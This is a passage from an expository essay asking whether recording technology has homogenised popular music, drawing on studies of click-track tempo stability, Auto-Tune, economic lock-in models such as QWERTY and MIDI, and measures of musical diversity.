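Suppose a song has four two-bar stretches at 118, 120, 122 and 120 beats per minute. The mean is 120. The tempos differ from it by −2, 0, 2 and 0, so the squared differences are 4, 0, 4 and 0, and their average is 2. The standard deviation is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Dividing by 120 and multiplying by 100 gives a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 1.2 per cent.

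Songs with known recording methods provided a scale. Those with tape loops, audible drum machines or sequenced drums usually had a CV below 0.2, and those with a drummer following a click usually fell between 0.2 and 0.5. Bands playing without a click or machine ranged from about 0.5 to 2. These boundaries are approximate. Chic's "Le Freak" scores 0.46, although guitarist Nile Rodgers said the band never used a click. Culture Club's "Karma Chameleon" used a drum machine but scores 0.63 because a technical fault made the machine speed up.

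| Chart year | Median CV of the fifteen hits (%) |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 1.51 |
| 1978 | 0.84 |
| 1979 | 0.46 |
| 1980 | 0.65 |
| 1982 | 0.44 |
| 1986 | 0.18 |
| 1994 | 0.03 |
| 1995 | 0.08 |

In 1978 three of the fifteen songs had a CV below 0.5, and in 1979 ten did. Carter and von Appen conclude that click tracks were the norm by 1979, and drum machines and sequencing by 1986.

Disco accounts for part of the sudden drop. Nine of the fifteen hits of 1979 were disco songs, and seven of those had a CV below 0.5. Disco is dance music, and its audience may have wanted a steady beat from the start. But the beat stayed steady after disco went out of fashion, and songs that few people would dance to became steady too. The slow songs in the sample had a median CV of 1.48 before 1979, the highest of any group, and 0.26 from 1979 onwards.

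Two larger studies found the same trend with less careful measurements. *The Beat Goes Static* (Roessner, 2017) covered every number one on the Billboard Hot 100 and its forerunners from 1955 to 2015. The average variation fell from about 4.8 per cent of the tempo in 1955–59 to about 0.85 per cent in 2010–14. A few songs with large tempo changes can pull up these averages, so they are not comparable with the medians in the table. Roessner acknowledged that his software misread some songs with a steady beat but no drums. If such songs were more common in the 1950s, the true fall was smaller than he measured.

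In *Have we sold our souls to the drum machine?*, Condit-Schultz and Clark (2024) used Spotify's tempo estimates for more than 45,000 tracks released between 1920 and 2020. They found significant changes in the stability of rock, country and blues. They acknowledge that the Spotify data contain many errors in beat placement and that their attempt to detect click tracks from the data was unreliable. Remasters may also bias the data by making older music look steadier than it was. Carter and von Appen discovered that record companies have quantised some old hits for reissue. Silver Convention's "Fly, Robin, Fly" had a CV of 0.21 on the original single and 0.01 on a 2010 remaster.

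Carter and von Appen's sample is the smallest of the three, but they checked the beats by ear and used the original recordings, so their figures are the best guide to the size and date of the change. However, the figures cover only the biggest hits. Condit-Schultz and Clark found that tempo in rock became more variable again during the 1990s, but the grunge and alternative bands of those years rarely reached the year-end top fifteen.

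Some musicians rebelled earlier than that. Bette Midler's "The Rose", a hit in 1980, slows down markedly five times, which Carter and von Appen hear as a possible reaction against disco's click tracks. Queen and Billy Joel had hits the same year with imitations of older rock and roll. The median CV rose that year, but two years later it was lower than ever. Musicians could evidently have a hit by standing out, but too few did so to reverse the trend.

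### Did listeners want it?

A recording can have a steady beat because listeners prefer one, because it makes the recording easier to build and edit, or because it saves studio time. If listeners prefer a steady beat, they should rate exact timing more highly than looser timing in a blind test.

For *Does it Swing?* (2019), Datseris, Ziereis and colleagues recorded a professional pianist playing twelve jazz pieces over a fixed bass and drum track. They made one version with his small timing deviations removed (the quantised version), one with them doubled and one with them reversed. Then 160 listeners, nearly all musicians, rated how much the music swung. The odds of a higher rating were 1.65 times as great for the quantised version as for the original (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 2.65), so the true advantage could be very small. Listeners found the quantised version no less natural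 than the original, and they rated the version with doubled deviations much lower.

This quantisation was mild, because the researchers kept the pianist's average balance of long and short notes and any general tendency to play ahead of or behind the beat. A producer who snaps every note to the nearest grid line removes more than the researchers did.

Senn, Kilchenmann and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expert Performance Microtiming on Listeners' Experience of Groove*, expected human timing to produce more groove, the pleasurable urge to move with the music, than quantised timing. They played short funk and swing passages for bass and drums to 79 music students and 81 other students, who rated the original and fully quantised versions equally high for groove. *Microtiming in Swing and Funk affects the body movement behavior* used data from the same sessions to track how much people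 moved. The music students responded strongly to tight timing that was not quite exact, while the other students' movements showed no effect of timing.

However, Hennig, Fleischmann and colleagues (2011) write in *The Nature and Perception of Fluctuations in Human Musical Rhythms* that listeners often think less of computer-perfect beats because they lack a human touch. Audio software even includes a "humanizing" feature that adds small errors. *Fluctuations of Hi-Hat Timing and Dynamics in a Virtuoso Drum Track* cites a listening test in which people preferred errors that drift gradually, as a human drummer's do, to random ones. But the test compared only these two kinds of error, so it doesn't show that people prefer either to exact timing.

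All these experiments deal with deviations of a few hundredths of a second or less around a fixed pulse. In both experiments with 160 listeners, the musicians played to a metronome or its equivalent. The variation that disappeared from the charts after 1978 was mainly of a different kind, the gradual change of tempo over a whole song. A drummer following a click can't speed up for the chorus but can still play with feel. In an article on the Rolling Stones, Carter and von Appen cite an experiment in which drummers told to sound "laid-back" placed the snare about 17 milliseconds late while following a click.

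*The Truth About Tempo Changes*, an article for musicians, argues that something was lost. Its tempo maps of songs by James Brown, the Beatles and others show similar rises and dips at similar points, which suggests that the bands were shaping the tempo and not just failing to hold it. The article argues that speeding up builds tension and slowing down releases it, though it concedes that listeners' reactions are hard to measure. A fair test would compare two versions of the same song, one with the band's original tempo changes and one without.

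Many of those changes may have been too small for anyone to notice. Carter and von Appen cite research that puts the smallest tempo change people consciously notice at about 2 per cent. In the worked example above, neighbouring stretches differ by only 1.7 per cent. Smaller changes can still affect people who are unaware of them, but listeners are unlikely to have demanded the removal of changes they didn't notice.

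Even a clear preference for exact timing would not show that the tools created it. The students in the groove experiment averaged about 24 years old, so they grew up with steady records, but musicians valued a steady beat long before they had machines to keep it. Other musicians called Chic's drummer, Tony Thompson, "the human metronome". To separate an old preference from an acquired one, researchers would have to compare generations of listeners, as Carter and von Appen recommend. If people who grew up before 1979 enjoy a wandering tempo more than younger people do, exposure is the likely reason.

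### The convenience of equal bars

The practical advantages of recording to a click track are easier to establish. Music Machinery's *In search of the click track* (2009) explains that when every bar has the same length, an engineer can move a phrase without upsetting the timing. If the first chorus runs at 120 beats per minute and the last at 126, a backing vocal recorded for one will not fit the other. A steady beat also helps with overdubbing, in which musicians add parts after the first recording. A guitarist who arrives a week later can follow the click instead of learning where the drummer rushed. Echoes and other effects set to repeat in time with the music also stay in time throughout.

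*What is tempo?* points out that a musician can easily program a click track to speed up and slow down, or to follow a live player. Some producers did vary the tempo, as in Chris de Burgh's "The Lady in Red", where the drum machine goes from 76.1 to 77.1 beats per minute at the first chorus. Others made the tempo sound free while the click continued. Near the end of Gloria Gaynor's "I Will Survive", the music seems to stop, but the pause lasts almost exactly three bars at the song's normal tempo.

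These examples show that producers who used a click could still vary the tempo, but had to plan each change. A band playing without one varies the tempo whether it means to or not. The click made a steady tempo the default, and most of the later hits keep to it, which makes the effect of the default unusually easy to see.

Some musicians accepted this reluctantly. Nirvana's producer wanted a click track for "Lithium", and Dave Grohl compared being asked to play to one with "getting stabbed in the heart with a rusty fork". His story is one person's memory from twenty years later, but it fits the idea that the people who had to assemble the recording were the ones who wanted a steady tempo.

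The claim about studio time is plausible too. If all the takes run at the same speed, an engineer can join the best parts of each, and the band doesn't have to keep playing until it gets everything right at once. Saving money is unlikely to be the only reason for using a click, though. The makers of the biggest hits could often afford more studio time than anyone else, and they were using clicks by 1979, for example on Michael Jackson's "Rock with You". Session logs for songs recorded with and without a click would show how many hours it saved.

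The quantised reissues are the hardest to explain by convenience in the studio, because nobody needs to add a guitar part when remastering a thirty-year-old record. Whoever quantised them may have thought modern listeners would prefer an exact beat, or wanted to make the tracks easier for DJs to mix. The companies did not publicise the changes, so the reason is uncertain.

Editing and overdubbing are the best-supported explanation for why popular music has kept a steady beat, though dancers' preferences were also important in disco. The listening tests suggest that audiences did not mind exact timing and may have slightly liked it. This weakens the premise that audiences come to prefer what they hear most.

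However, the homogenisation argument may not require tastes to change. If audiences are indifferent, a style can persist simply because it is convenient. But a musician who departs from it should then find listeners willing to follow, as Midler did.

### Auto-Tune

Convenience and taste are easier to tell apart with pitch correction. Auto-Tune, which came out in 1997, detects the pitch of a singer's voice and moves it towards the nearest note of a chosen scale. Drawing on the critic Simon Reynolds, Cohen (2024) writes in *Synths and Sensibility* that Auto-Tune's inventor was Andy Hildebrand, a mathematician who had helped Exxon model oil fields. Hildebrand meant it to smooth out small imperfections unnoticed, and studios have used it that way on many recordings.

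A control called Retune Speed sets how quickly the voice reaches the corrected note. At the usual settings, between 10 and 50, the pitch moves gradually and the result can pass for good singing. At 0 it moves instantly, so a singer who slides up from one note to the next seems to jump between them, which a human voice can't do. Producers liked this strange sound, and Cher, T-Pain, Kanye West and Future all had hits with it.

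People who set the control to 0 wanted the effect. Saving effort does not explain the choice, because setting it to 20 is just as easy, and a producer who only wanted to correct a flat note could have done so without the audience noticing. The tool made the sound available, but artists and listeners had to like it before it could become a style.

Cohen reports that some musicians who first dismissed Auto-Tune as a source of "false notes" later used it themselves, as audiences came to find the sound recognisable and captivating. This fits the premise about taste, since the sound was available before people came to like it. The taste was not entirely new, because listeners already knew robotic voices from an older device, the vocoder. A hit record is also weak evidence that people like a particular effect, as they may have bought Cher's 1998 single "Believe" for its tune. A better test would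 be to play the same vocal with and without the effect to people who have heard a lot of Auto-Tune and to people who have heard little.

The wish to stand out also helped to create this style, so it can lead artists to a new common sound as well as away from an old one. The extreme setting attracted attention because other singers didn't sound like that. Once many of them did, it no longer set anyone apart, and an uncorrected voice could become the artistic statement that Ng describes.

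The unnoticed kind of correction may affect taste differently. Listeners can't ask for an effect they don't know is there, but years of hearing perfectly tuned voices could make an ordinary singer sound out of tune to them. That would put pressure on singers who would rather leave the software off. This remains a conjecture until someone compares listeners with different amounts of exposure. Familiarity also doesn't make everyone like the effect. Cohen accepts that Auto-Tune may be the defining instrument of this century's popular music, but says it is not to his taste.

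## When tools and tastes settle on a local optimum

To say that art is stuck is to claim that a better style exists and that there is some reason why musicians don't play it or why those who try it fail. A style's longevity alone doesn't show that art is stuck, because a style can last for decades if nobody has found a better one. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether industries can get stuck in this way, and much of their reasoning applies to music.

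### A landscape of styles

We can picture every possible style as a point on a map, with similar styles close together. The height of the ground shows how much money or satisfaction each style brings. A local optimum is a hilltop with a higher hill some distance away.

Local optima arise when the features of a style depend on one another. Suppose a producer chooses between a steady and a flexible tempo, and between loops and live players. Loops at a steady tempo score 6. Loops at a flexible tempo score 2, because they drift out of time. Live players at a steady tempo score 5, because she pays for musicians but doesn't let them speed up into the chorus. Live players at a flexible tempo score 8. If she starts with loops at a steady tempo and changes one thing at a time, either change lowers the score, and she may well conclude that she already has the best style.

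A producer who changes both things at once will discover the higher hill, and others can then copy her. With thousands of musicians, somebody will probably do this eventually, by accident or out of stubbornness. A landscape with many hills can therefore delay change but can't easily prevent it. The range will settle permanently only if musicians who make both changes fail, which can happen if the height of each hill depends on how many people are already on it.

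### Increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur studied choices that become more attractive as more people make them, a property known as increasing returns. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and people may drive on either side of the road. At first they use both sides, but once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it. That side need not be the better one, and a small reward for using the other would probably persuade nobody.

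In Arthur's model, users arrive in random order and permanently choose one of two technologies. Half prefer A and half prefer B. In the numerical version in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, a new user gets a benefit of 10 from her favourite technology or 8 from the other, plus 1 for every ten people who have already adopted the one she chooses. At first everyone picks their favourite, so the lead moves back and forth like a running count of coin tosses. But once A is more than twenty adopters ahead, its lead outweighs the difference in taste, and even people who prefer B choose A, so A's lead can only grow.

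If payoffs instead fell with each adopter, users would switch to whichever technology was behind, and both would survive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as suitable dam sites run out. Boredom might have the same effect in music by making a style less rewarding as it spreads.

The users in this example differ in taste, so neither technology is best for everyone. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, argued that a whole population can also end up with the worse choice. In his example, the first adopters get a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B, and every ten adopters of a technology raise its payoff, by 1 for A and by 3 for B. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next user, and nobody adopts B. If each payoff holds for ten people, a hundred users receive a total of 1,450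 from A, but would have received 1,750 from B.

### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gave the typewriter keyboard as a real case. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of his early machine by trial and error so that its typebars would jam less often. In the 1880s rival manufacturers sold machines that had no typebars to jam. Some came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, had enough letters to write over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the American industry was rapidly adopting QWERTY.

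David's explanation was touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which teachers adapted to QWERTY from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the keyboard they expected to find at work. Because manufacturers could change their keys cheaply and typists could not easily retrain their fingers, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option between 1895 and 1905. They were adapting their product to habits that an earlier product had created, much as toolmakers do in the homogenisation argument.

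David identified three conditions for such lock-in. The parts of a system must fit together, as typists and keyboards do. The system must become cheaper or more useful as more people join it. And people must have made investments they cannot easily undo.

### The case against harmful lock-in

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that QWERTY was about as good as any alternative. David had relied on claims for the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, including US Navy experiments in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days. *The Dvorak Keyboard* describes a 1944 Navy study for which only fourteen typists were selected. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most, but Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of how typing schools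 helped QWERTY to win. Lock-in may therefore have been real but done little harm here.

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, distinguishes three situations that people call "lock-in". In the first, chance selects one of several equally good options. In the second, people make a sensible choice that they regret in hindsight. In the third, they fail to adopt something better even though they know about it and could get it. Liebowitz and Margolis think only this third kind, which they call remediable error, counts against the market, and they knew of no convincing example of it.

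They expect such errors to be rare because somebody can usually make money by correcting them. A company that owned B in Arthur's second example could pay the first ten users a little over 6 each to choose it, and the next ten a little over 3 each. B would then pay as well as an untried A, and would soon pay better. The company would have spent about 90, which it could recover from later users.

A head start can be overcome. Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, which could record for longer. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

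Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes a laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in which people chose between competing platforms. In sixty runs they never got stuck on the inferior one, even when it had a head start. Heggedal and Helland (2012) repeated the experiment and got the same result, but when they raised some payoffs for outcomes on which rational players would not settle, the result no longer held. People can evidently escape an inferior standard, but whether they do may depend on details that seem unimportant.

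The remedies that Liebowitz and Margolis describe are less likely to work for art. Nobody owns a style, so a record company that pays for the first five albums in a new genre can't charge the hundreds of bands that copy them. This gives it less reason to fund those albums. The benefits of a new style are also harder to foresee. People buying a video recorder in 1977 could judge what extra hours of tape were worth to them, but a listener can hardly know how much she would enjoy a style that does not yet exist. Puffert argues that imperfect foresight of this kind is typical of the cases that interest proponents of lock-in.

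But compatibility matters much less in art. A household with a Betamax machine could not play its neighbours' VHS tapes, but anyone can play a country song after a techno track on the same equipment. Musicians who play together need some common ground, and so do dancers, but someone listening at home needs very little.

### A model with two styles

A small example shows how much depends on the strength of these forces. All its numbers are invented. Makers choose between styles A and B, whose shares of total output add up to 1. A maker whose style has share s earns

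v(0.4 + 0.6s) − (6 − 4s)

Here v is the value listeners would get from a style if they were fully used to it, which is 10 for A and 14 for B. The first bracket represents familiarity. Listeners get only 40 per cent of that value from a style they never hear, and all of it from one they hear everywhere. The second bracket is the production cost, which is 6 for a very rare style, because its makers have no presets or loops to help them, and 2 for a universal one, because toolmakers have made it easy to produce.

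| A's share (%) | A pays | B pays | A minus B | A minus B, with boredom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 12.0 | −14.0 | −5.0 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 8.9 | −8.4 | −3.9 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 5.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| 62.5 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 0.0 | −2.25 |
| 75 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | −1.7 |
| 100 | 8.0 | −0.4 | 8.4 | −0.6 |

Without boredom, makers of either style earn the same when A has 62.5 per cent of output. Above that share, makers move to A, which raises its share further, and below it they move to B. If an early tool happens to push A past 62.5 per cent, everyone ends up making A and earning 8. They would earn 12 if everyone made B, but the first musician to leave A gets −0.4. A grant of 5 for anyone who makes B would change nothing, while a grant of 9 would eventually move everyone to B. Arthur similarly warns that small subsidies to the excluded option don't revive it, and large ones can drive out the dominant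 option.

In this example, A's dominance depends on listeners' familiarity with it. If listeners got the full value from each style however rare it was, the first musician to leave A would earn 14 − 6 = 8, the same as before. Without familiarity, cheaper production would keep her in A only if it saved A's makers more than 4. This dependence on familiarity is a weak point in the homogenisation argument, because the evidence that exposure creates a taste for whole styles is mixed.

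Now suppose that listeners get bored with what they hear everywhere. Subtract 9s² from each payoff, so that boredom costs a universal style 9 and a very rare one almost nothing. A's payoff minus B's becomes

−5 + 4.4 × A's share

Even when everyone makes A, this comes to −0.6, so B always has the higher payoff and the lock-in on A has disappeared. In that world, A's makers get −1 and the first to switch gets −0.4. It doesn't matter that both figures are negative, because adding the same amount to every payoff would not change anyone's choice.

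Output is still uniform, because everyone now ends up making B. If a number k, the strength of boredom, replaces the 9, A can stay locked in as long as k is below 8.4. Between 8.4 and 14, B takes over from any starting point. Above 14 the two styles coexist, and at 16 A makes up about a fifth of output. Weak boredom can therefore leave makers stuck on the inferior style, moderate boredom moves them all to the better one, and only strong boredom produces variety. Two people who agree about everything else in the example could still disagree about whether art gets stuck, because they would be guessing at k, which nobody has measured for a whole style.

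The cost of entry matters just as much. A musician who has spent years on A may have to retrain, buy equipment and find new listeners before she can earn anything from B. The notes in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* give the general rule that people keep the old technology unless the gain from the new one, discounted over time, exceeds the cost of switching. With boredom at 9, the first musician to switch gains only 0.6. If the cost of entry, spread over her career, exceeds that, A is locked in again. If it is 1, switching is worthwhile only after about 9 per cent of makers have left A.

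Beginners have less to lose by choosing B, since they have to learn one style or the other anyway. If B is as easy to learn as A, the lock-in may end when the established players retire. It may last longer if beginners can only find teachers and tools for A. A loss of unaided skill would make it harder for everyone to start, so the premise about local optima may depend on the premise about skill.

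The example also treats all listeners as a single audience, although music often develops in small scenes. In *Have you ever seen a goth downtown?*, Danco recalls from his time in a band that groups from Toronto and Montreal converged on one style, while a group from a distant suburb sounded like nothing he has heard before or since. He thinks a small audience that sees a performer all the time allows odder styles to develop than a large audience that pays occasional attention.

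This is one musician's memory, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose forty musicians play to local listeners who hear nobody else. Everyone elsewhere makes A, so A costs 2 to produce and B costs 6. Even without boredom, B is the better choice within this scene once 24 of the forty play it. Twenty-four friends can switch together more easily than three-eighths of the world's musicians, and their style can survive even if it makes up almost none of the world's output.

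### MIDI and the keyboard player's note

MIDI seems to meet David's three conditions for lock-in. A keyboard and a synthesizer must exchange the same messages, each new device makes the standard more useful to owners of the others, and a studio full of MIDI equipment is expensive to replace.

Jaron Lanier argued in his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget* that this lock-in has narrowed music. As Fourmilab summarises his case, programmers make design decisions without seeing the drawbacks, and those decisions become almost impossible to change once many independent programs rely on them. This is how other musicians became bound by a keyboard player's idea of a note. In *The tragedy of MIDI*, Perlin points out that a violinist can make hundreds of subtle changes to a sound every second, which MIDI cannot capture accurately. In a review of Lanier's book, quoted in The Rehearsal Studio's *Variation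 on a Joke* (2010), the novelist Zadie Smith adds the example of a soprano's coloratura and writes that MIDI became "too big to fail, too big to change".

Lanier thinks software is even more prone to this than railways are, because every program must follow an arbitrary standard with absolute precision. New Music USA's *Same As It Ever Was* quotes his railway example of London Underground lines whose narrow tunnels, more than a century old, leave no room to ventilate air-conditioned trains.

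Lanier's claim about MIDI can apply only to the parts that a machine plays. A soprano who wants her coloratura on a record can sing into a microphone, and the workstation stores the sound itself, including every slide between notes, without using MIDI. Singers have recorded this way throughout the MIDI era. Machine-played parts do make up much of modern music, and a producer who can't afford a string section may settle for a keyboard imitation. The price of violinists then restricts her, since MIDI doesn't stop her from recording them.

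MIDI has also been easier to change than Smith's phrase suggests. The original standard included pitch bend, which lets a player slide a note up or down, but it bends all the notes on a channel together, so a player holding a chord on one channel cannot bend just one of its notes. In 2018 manufacturers adopted an extension called MIDI Polyphonic Expression, which gives each note its own channel. MIDI 2.0 followed in 2020 and replaced the old scale of 128 steps with much finer ones. These changes took more than thirty years, which is evidence of lock-in. But the new equipment can still work with the old, so musicians did not have to abandon the standard to improve it.

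A common interface can also increase variety. According to Tiny Mix Tapes' *In Appreciation of MIDI*, after 1983 buyers could link equipment from different companies for the first time. A small firm could therefore sell one strange synthesizer to people who already owned a keyboard. New Music USA's *What to Ware* describes how MIDI separated the keyboard or drum pads from the device that makes the sound. This gave musicians a "Lego-like flexibility" to build new instruments, but it also broke the close connection between body and sound that players of most traditional instruments have.

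MIDI was probably not a remediable error by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard. According to Fourmilab's summary, its designers did not see the drawbacks. If so, the mistake became clear only in hindsight. A richer format might also have been too expensive in 1983.

Lock-in on an interface is different from lock-in on a style. Most people who write novels in English use a QWERTY keyboard, but the layout has little influence on their plots. MIDI is more likely to affect the music, because it encodes the notes. If it does, slides and in-between pitches should have become rarer in genres that adopted it than in similar genres that kept recording live players. Neither Lanier's manifesto nor the summaries of his book include such a comparison, so his claim remains a plausible suspicion about machine-played parts.

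The tools might still have narrowed what musicians imagine. The composer who quotes Lanier for New Music USA suspects that notated music has become more conventional, though he doesn't blame a particular standard. He fears musicians will come to believe that the things technology has made possible "are the only things that are possible". Musicians who think this way may not consider using a microphone, even if they have one. This narrowing is harder to test for, because people can't easily report ideas they didn't have.

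### By whose standard is another style better?

The Rehearsal Studio argues that MIDI has dulled people's hearing so much that they neither know how to listen more closely nor care. If that is right, there is little point in asking them whether they have lost anything. Perlin makes a similar point about new media in general, writing that younger generations often don't know what has been lost and so don't miss it. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such cases in the 1980s as adaptive preferences, using the example of the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

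The two-style example avoided this difficulty by giving B a value of 14, but nobody in a world of A experiences that value. Listeners there get 10 from A and would get 5.6 from B, so they consider A better. In a world of B, listeners get 14 from B and would get 4 from A, so they consider B better. Saying that B really is better requires comparing the enjoyment of two populations with different tastes.

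Economists face a milder version of this problem. Arthur notes that when a technology improves with use, whether it is better than its rivals depends partly on how many people have adopted it. He thinks steam cars might have been better than petrol ones if engineers had developed them as fully. Liebowitz and Margolis say nobody can prove or disprove a similar claim about electric cars, because it depends on what people would have learned. But engineers can at least agree to compare cars by speed and fuel consumption, whereas the tools used to make art may also have changed what people want from it.

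A critic could appeal to the tastes people had before the tool arrived. The tool cannot have formed those tastes, and they can show that people accepted a change unwillingly. Dave Grohl knew what it was like to play without a click track, so his dislike of it is more informative than a younger drummer's indifference. But earlier tools had helped to form the older tastes. Perlin's mother described the radio of her girlhood with a rapture that he can understand but not feel, and radio was once new too. Anyone who always sided with the previous generation would have rejected heavy metal and studio-made reggae when they first appeared.

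Informed tastes are a better guide. John Stuart Mill argued in the 1860s that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that nearly everyone with experience of both prefers. To apply this to styles, researchers could take people who grew up with style A and people who grew up with style B, and let each group live with the other style until they knew it well. If both groups then preferred B, having grown up with it could not explain why they agreed. If each group still preferred its own style, the test would give no reason to call either one better.

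The New Music USA composer offers some testimony of this kind, saying that once experimental scores by John Cage and others have expanded people's minds, returning to a world without them can feel like wearing a straitjacket. But people who take the trouble to perform Cage were probably unusually open to his music already. People who know two styles well may also listen more closely than most, and their preference may not suit someone who plays music while cooking. Above all, nobody can give informed testimony about a style that doesn't exist yet.

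Judging by variety does not require ranking A and B. People differ, and a world with both styles can serve those who would prefer either. Variety also matters because if B dies out completely, nobody can gain the experience of both styles that Mill's test requires.

But variety can lower what makers earn. In the example without boredom, makers earn 4.4 on average when they are split evenly between the styles, compared with 8 when everyone makes A, because listeners know each style less well and toolmakers have made neither as cheap to produce. Variety is also not enough by itself. A program that strings notes together at random could produce any number of different pieces that nobody wants to hear, so taste is still needed to judge which differences matter.

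To show that a particular neglected style would be better, a critic should rely on informed tastes, since they come from people who know what they are comparing. But art could be stuck in a narrow range even if nothing outside it were better, and she could object to the loss of variety instead. She would then have to say how much extra effort by musicians and lost enjoyment for listeners it would be worth to restore that variety.

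## Whether popular music has become more alike

A critic should show that popular music has lost variety before asking anyone to pay to restore it. Researchers have looked for this loss in recordings, melodies and digital scores, mostly from the 1950s onwards. Their results seem to contradict one another, often because they measured different things.

### Styles, spread and complexity

A simple count of styles gives a style with one song as much weight as a style with a thousand. The effective number of styles avoids this. It is the number of equally common styles that would be as varied as the actual mix, and a standard formula for it is

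N = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of songs in style i. The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which is higher when the style of a randomly picked song is harder to guess. If a chart has four styles, each with 25 per cent of the songs, N is 4. If the shares are 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.23 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.94, and N is about 2.6. For the ten thousand musicians imagined earlier, with 95 per cent in one style and the rest spread over fifty others, N is about 1.5.

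Another common measure is 1 divided by the chance that two songs picked at random share a style. In the uneven chart that chance is 0.52, which gives an effective number of 1.9. This is lower than 2.6 because the second measure gives rare styles less weight. The choice of measure may not matter much in practice. *Recording artist career comparison through audio content analysis* examined the variety of sounds used by six artists, including Patsy Cline and Radiohead, and the two measures gave very similar results.

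Neither formula measures how different the styles are. Four kinds of heavy metal count as four styles, just as metal, reggae, polka and rap do. Researchers therefore also measure disparity, or spread. If four songs score 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the prominence of their drums, the standard deviation is about 2.2. If they score 4.4, 4.8, 5.2 and 5.6, all four still differ, but the standard deviation is only about 0.45.

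A finding that songs have become simpler does not by itself show that they have become more alike, because complexity is a property of a single song. Ten nursery rhymes with ten different tunes, for example, would be simple but varied. One way to measure complexity is by how uncertain a listener would be about the next sound after hearing the present one. In a song that always alternates between two chords, the next chord is certain and the complexity is 0 bits. If both chords are always equally likely to come next, it is 1 bit.

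### Has the range of sounds narrowed?

The largest study to find growing sameness is by Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*. They used 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010 in the Million Song Dataset, a public collection of measurements computed from commercial recordings. They gave each beat a code for its timbre, took samples of a million beats from each period, and counted how often each code occurred. To the counts they fitted a curve of the form

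P(z) ∝ (c + z)^−β

where z is the number of times a timbre occurs and c is a constant. A smaller β means that common timbres are more dominant. From 1965 it fell steadily towards 4, so the common timbres were becoming more common and the rare ones rarer.

The timbres that dominated one period were often rare in another, and Serrà and colleagues think this turnover could hide the narrowing range of timbres from listeners. A listener in 2005 would have heard many sounds that were unusual in 1975, even if fewer sounds were in regular use.

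Mauch and colleagues found that diversity in the American singles chart fell and then recovered after 1986, rather than declining steadily. They analysed thirty seconds from each song and covered 86 per cent of the Billboard Hot 100. Software sorted the chord changes and timbres into sixteen "topics", such as "drums, aggressive, percussive" and "piano, orchestra, harmonic". Both the effective number of topics and the spread between songs fell and then recovered, though the dip was in timbre rather than harmony.

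These results can both be right. Serrà and colleagues pooled the beats of many songs, so they measured the range of sounds in use, not the differences between songs. Suppose ten songs all use the same twenty timbres in equal amounts, so the pool is varied but the songs are identical in timbre. If each song then uses only one timbre of its own, the pool shrinks to ten timbres, but no two songs share one. Homogenisation concerns differences between works, so the pooled result is only indirect evidence of it.

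Parmer and Ahn (2019), in *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music*, used the same dataset but compared songs with one another. They found 6,661 Hot 100 hits in it and measured how far each differed from the other hits of its year, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of sound i in the song, and qᵢ is its share in the other hits. If the song and the other hits both use the same two sounds equally, D is 0. If the song still uses them equally but the other hits use one 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent, D is about 0.74.

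By this measure, the hits of 2010 were no more alike in pitch or rhythm than those of fifty years before, but they were more alike in loudness. In timbre, hits grew more alike for a time and then less so. Mauch and colleagues found a similar pattern, but the dates don't match well. Parmer and Ahn place the change of direction between 1983 and 1991, when diversity was near its lowest in the other study. The evidence that timbre temporarily narrowed among hits is therefore better than the evidence for exactly when it did, and neither study supports the claim that hits have steadily become more alike overall.

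A style can still become more uniform while the chart as a whole becomes more diverse. Singh and Nakamura (2022), in *Dynamic cluster structure and predictive modelling of music creation style distributions*, reanalysed Mauch and colleagues' data and sorted the songs into five groups by timbre. The songs in one group became more alike between the 1990s and the 2000s, while overall diversity was approaching its peak.

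### Simpler melodies

The evidence of simplification is more consistent for melody. Hamilton and Pearce (2024), in *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody based on U.S. charts*, studied 1,131 melodies from the top five American singles of each year since 1950. Most songs had several melodies, such as one for the verse and one for the chorus. People transcribed the melodies by hand, which avoids the errors software makes when extracting a tune from a recording. Hamilton and Pearce looked for sudden changes in eight melodic features and found strong evidence of two, around 1975 and 2000, and weaker evidence of another around 1996.

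| Years | Average step between notes (semitones) | Range holding two-thirds of the notes (semitones) | Notes per second | Notes per bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1974 | 2.3 | 7 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 1975–1999 | 2.1 | 6 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2000–2022 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 6.3 |

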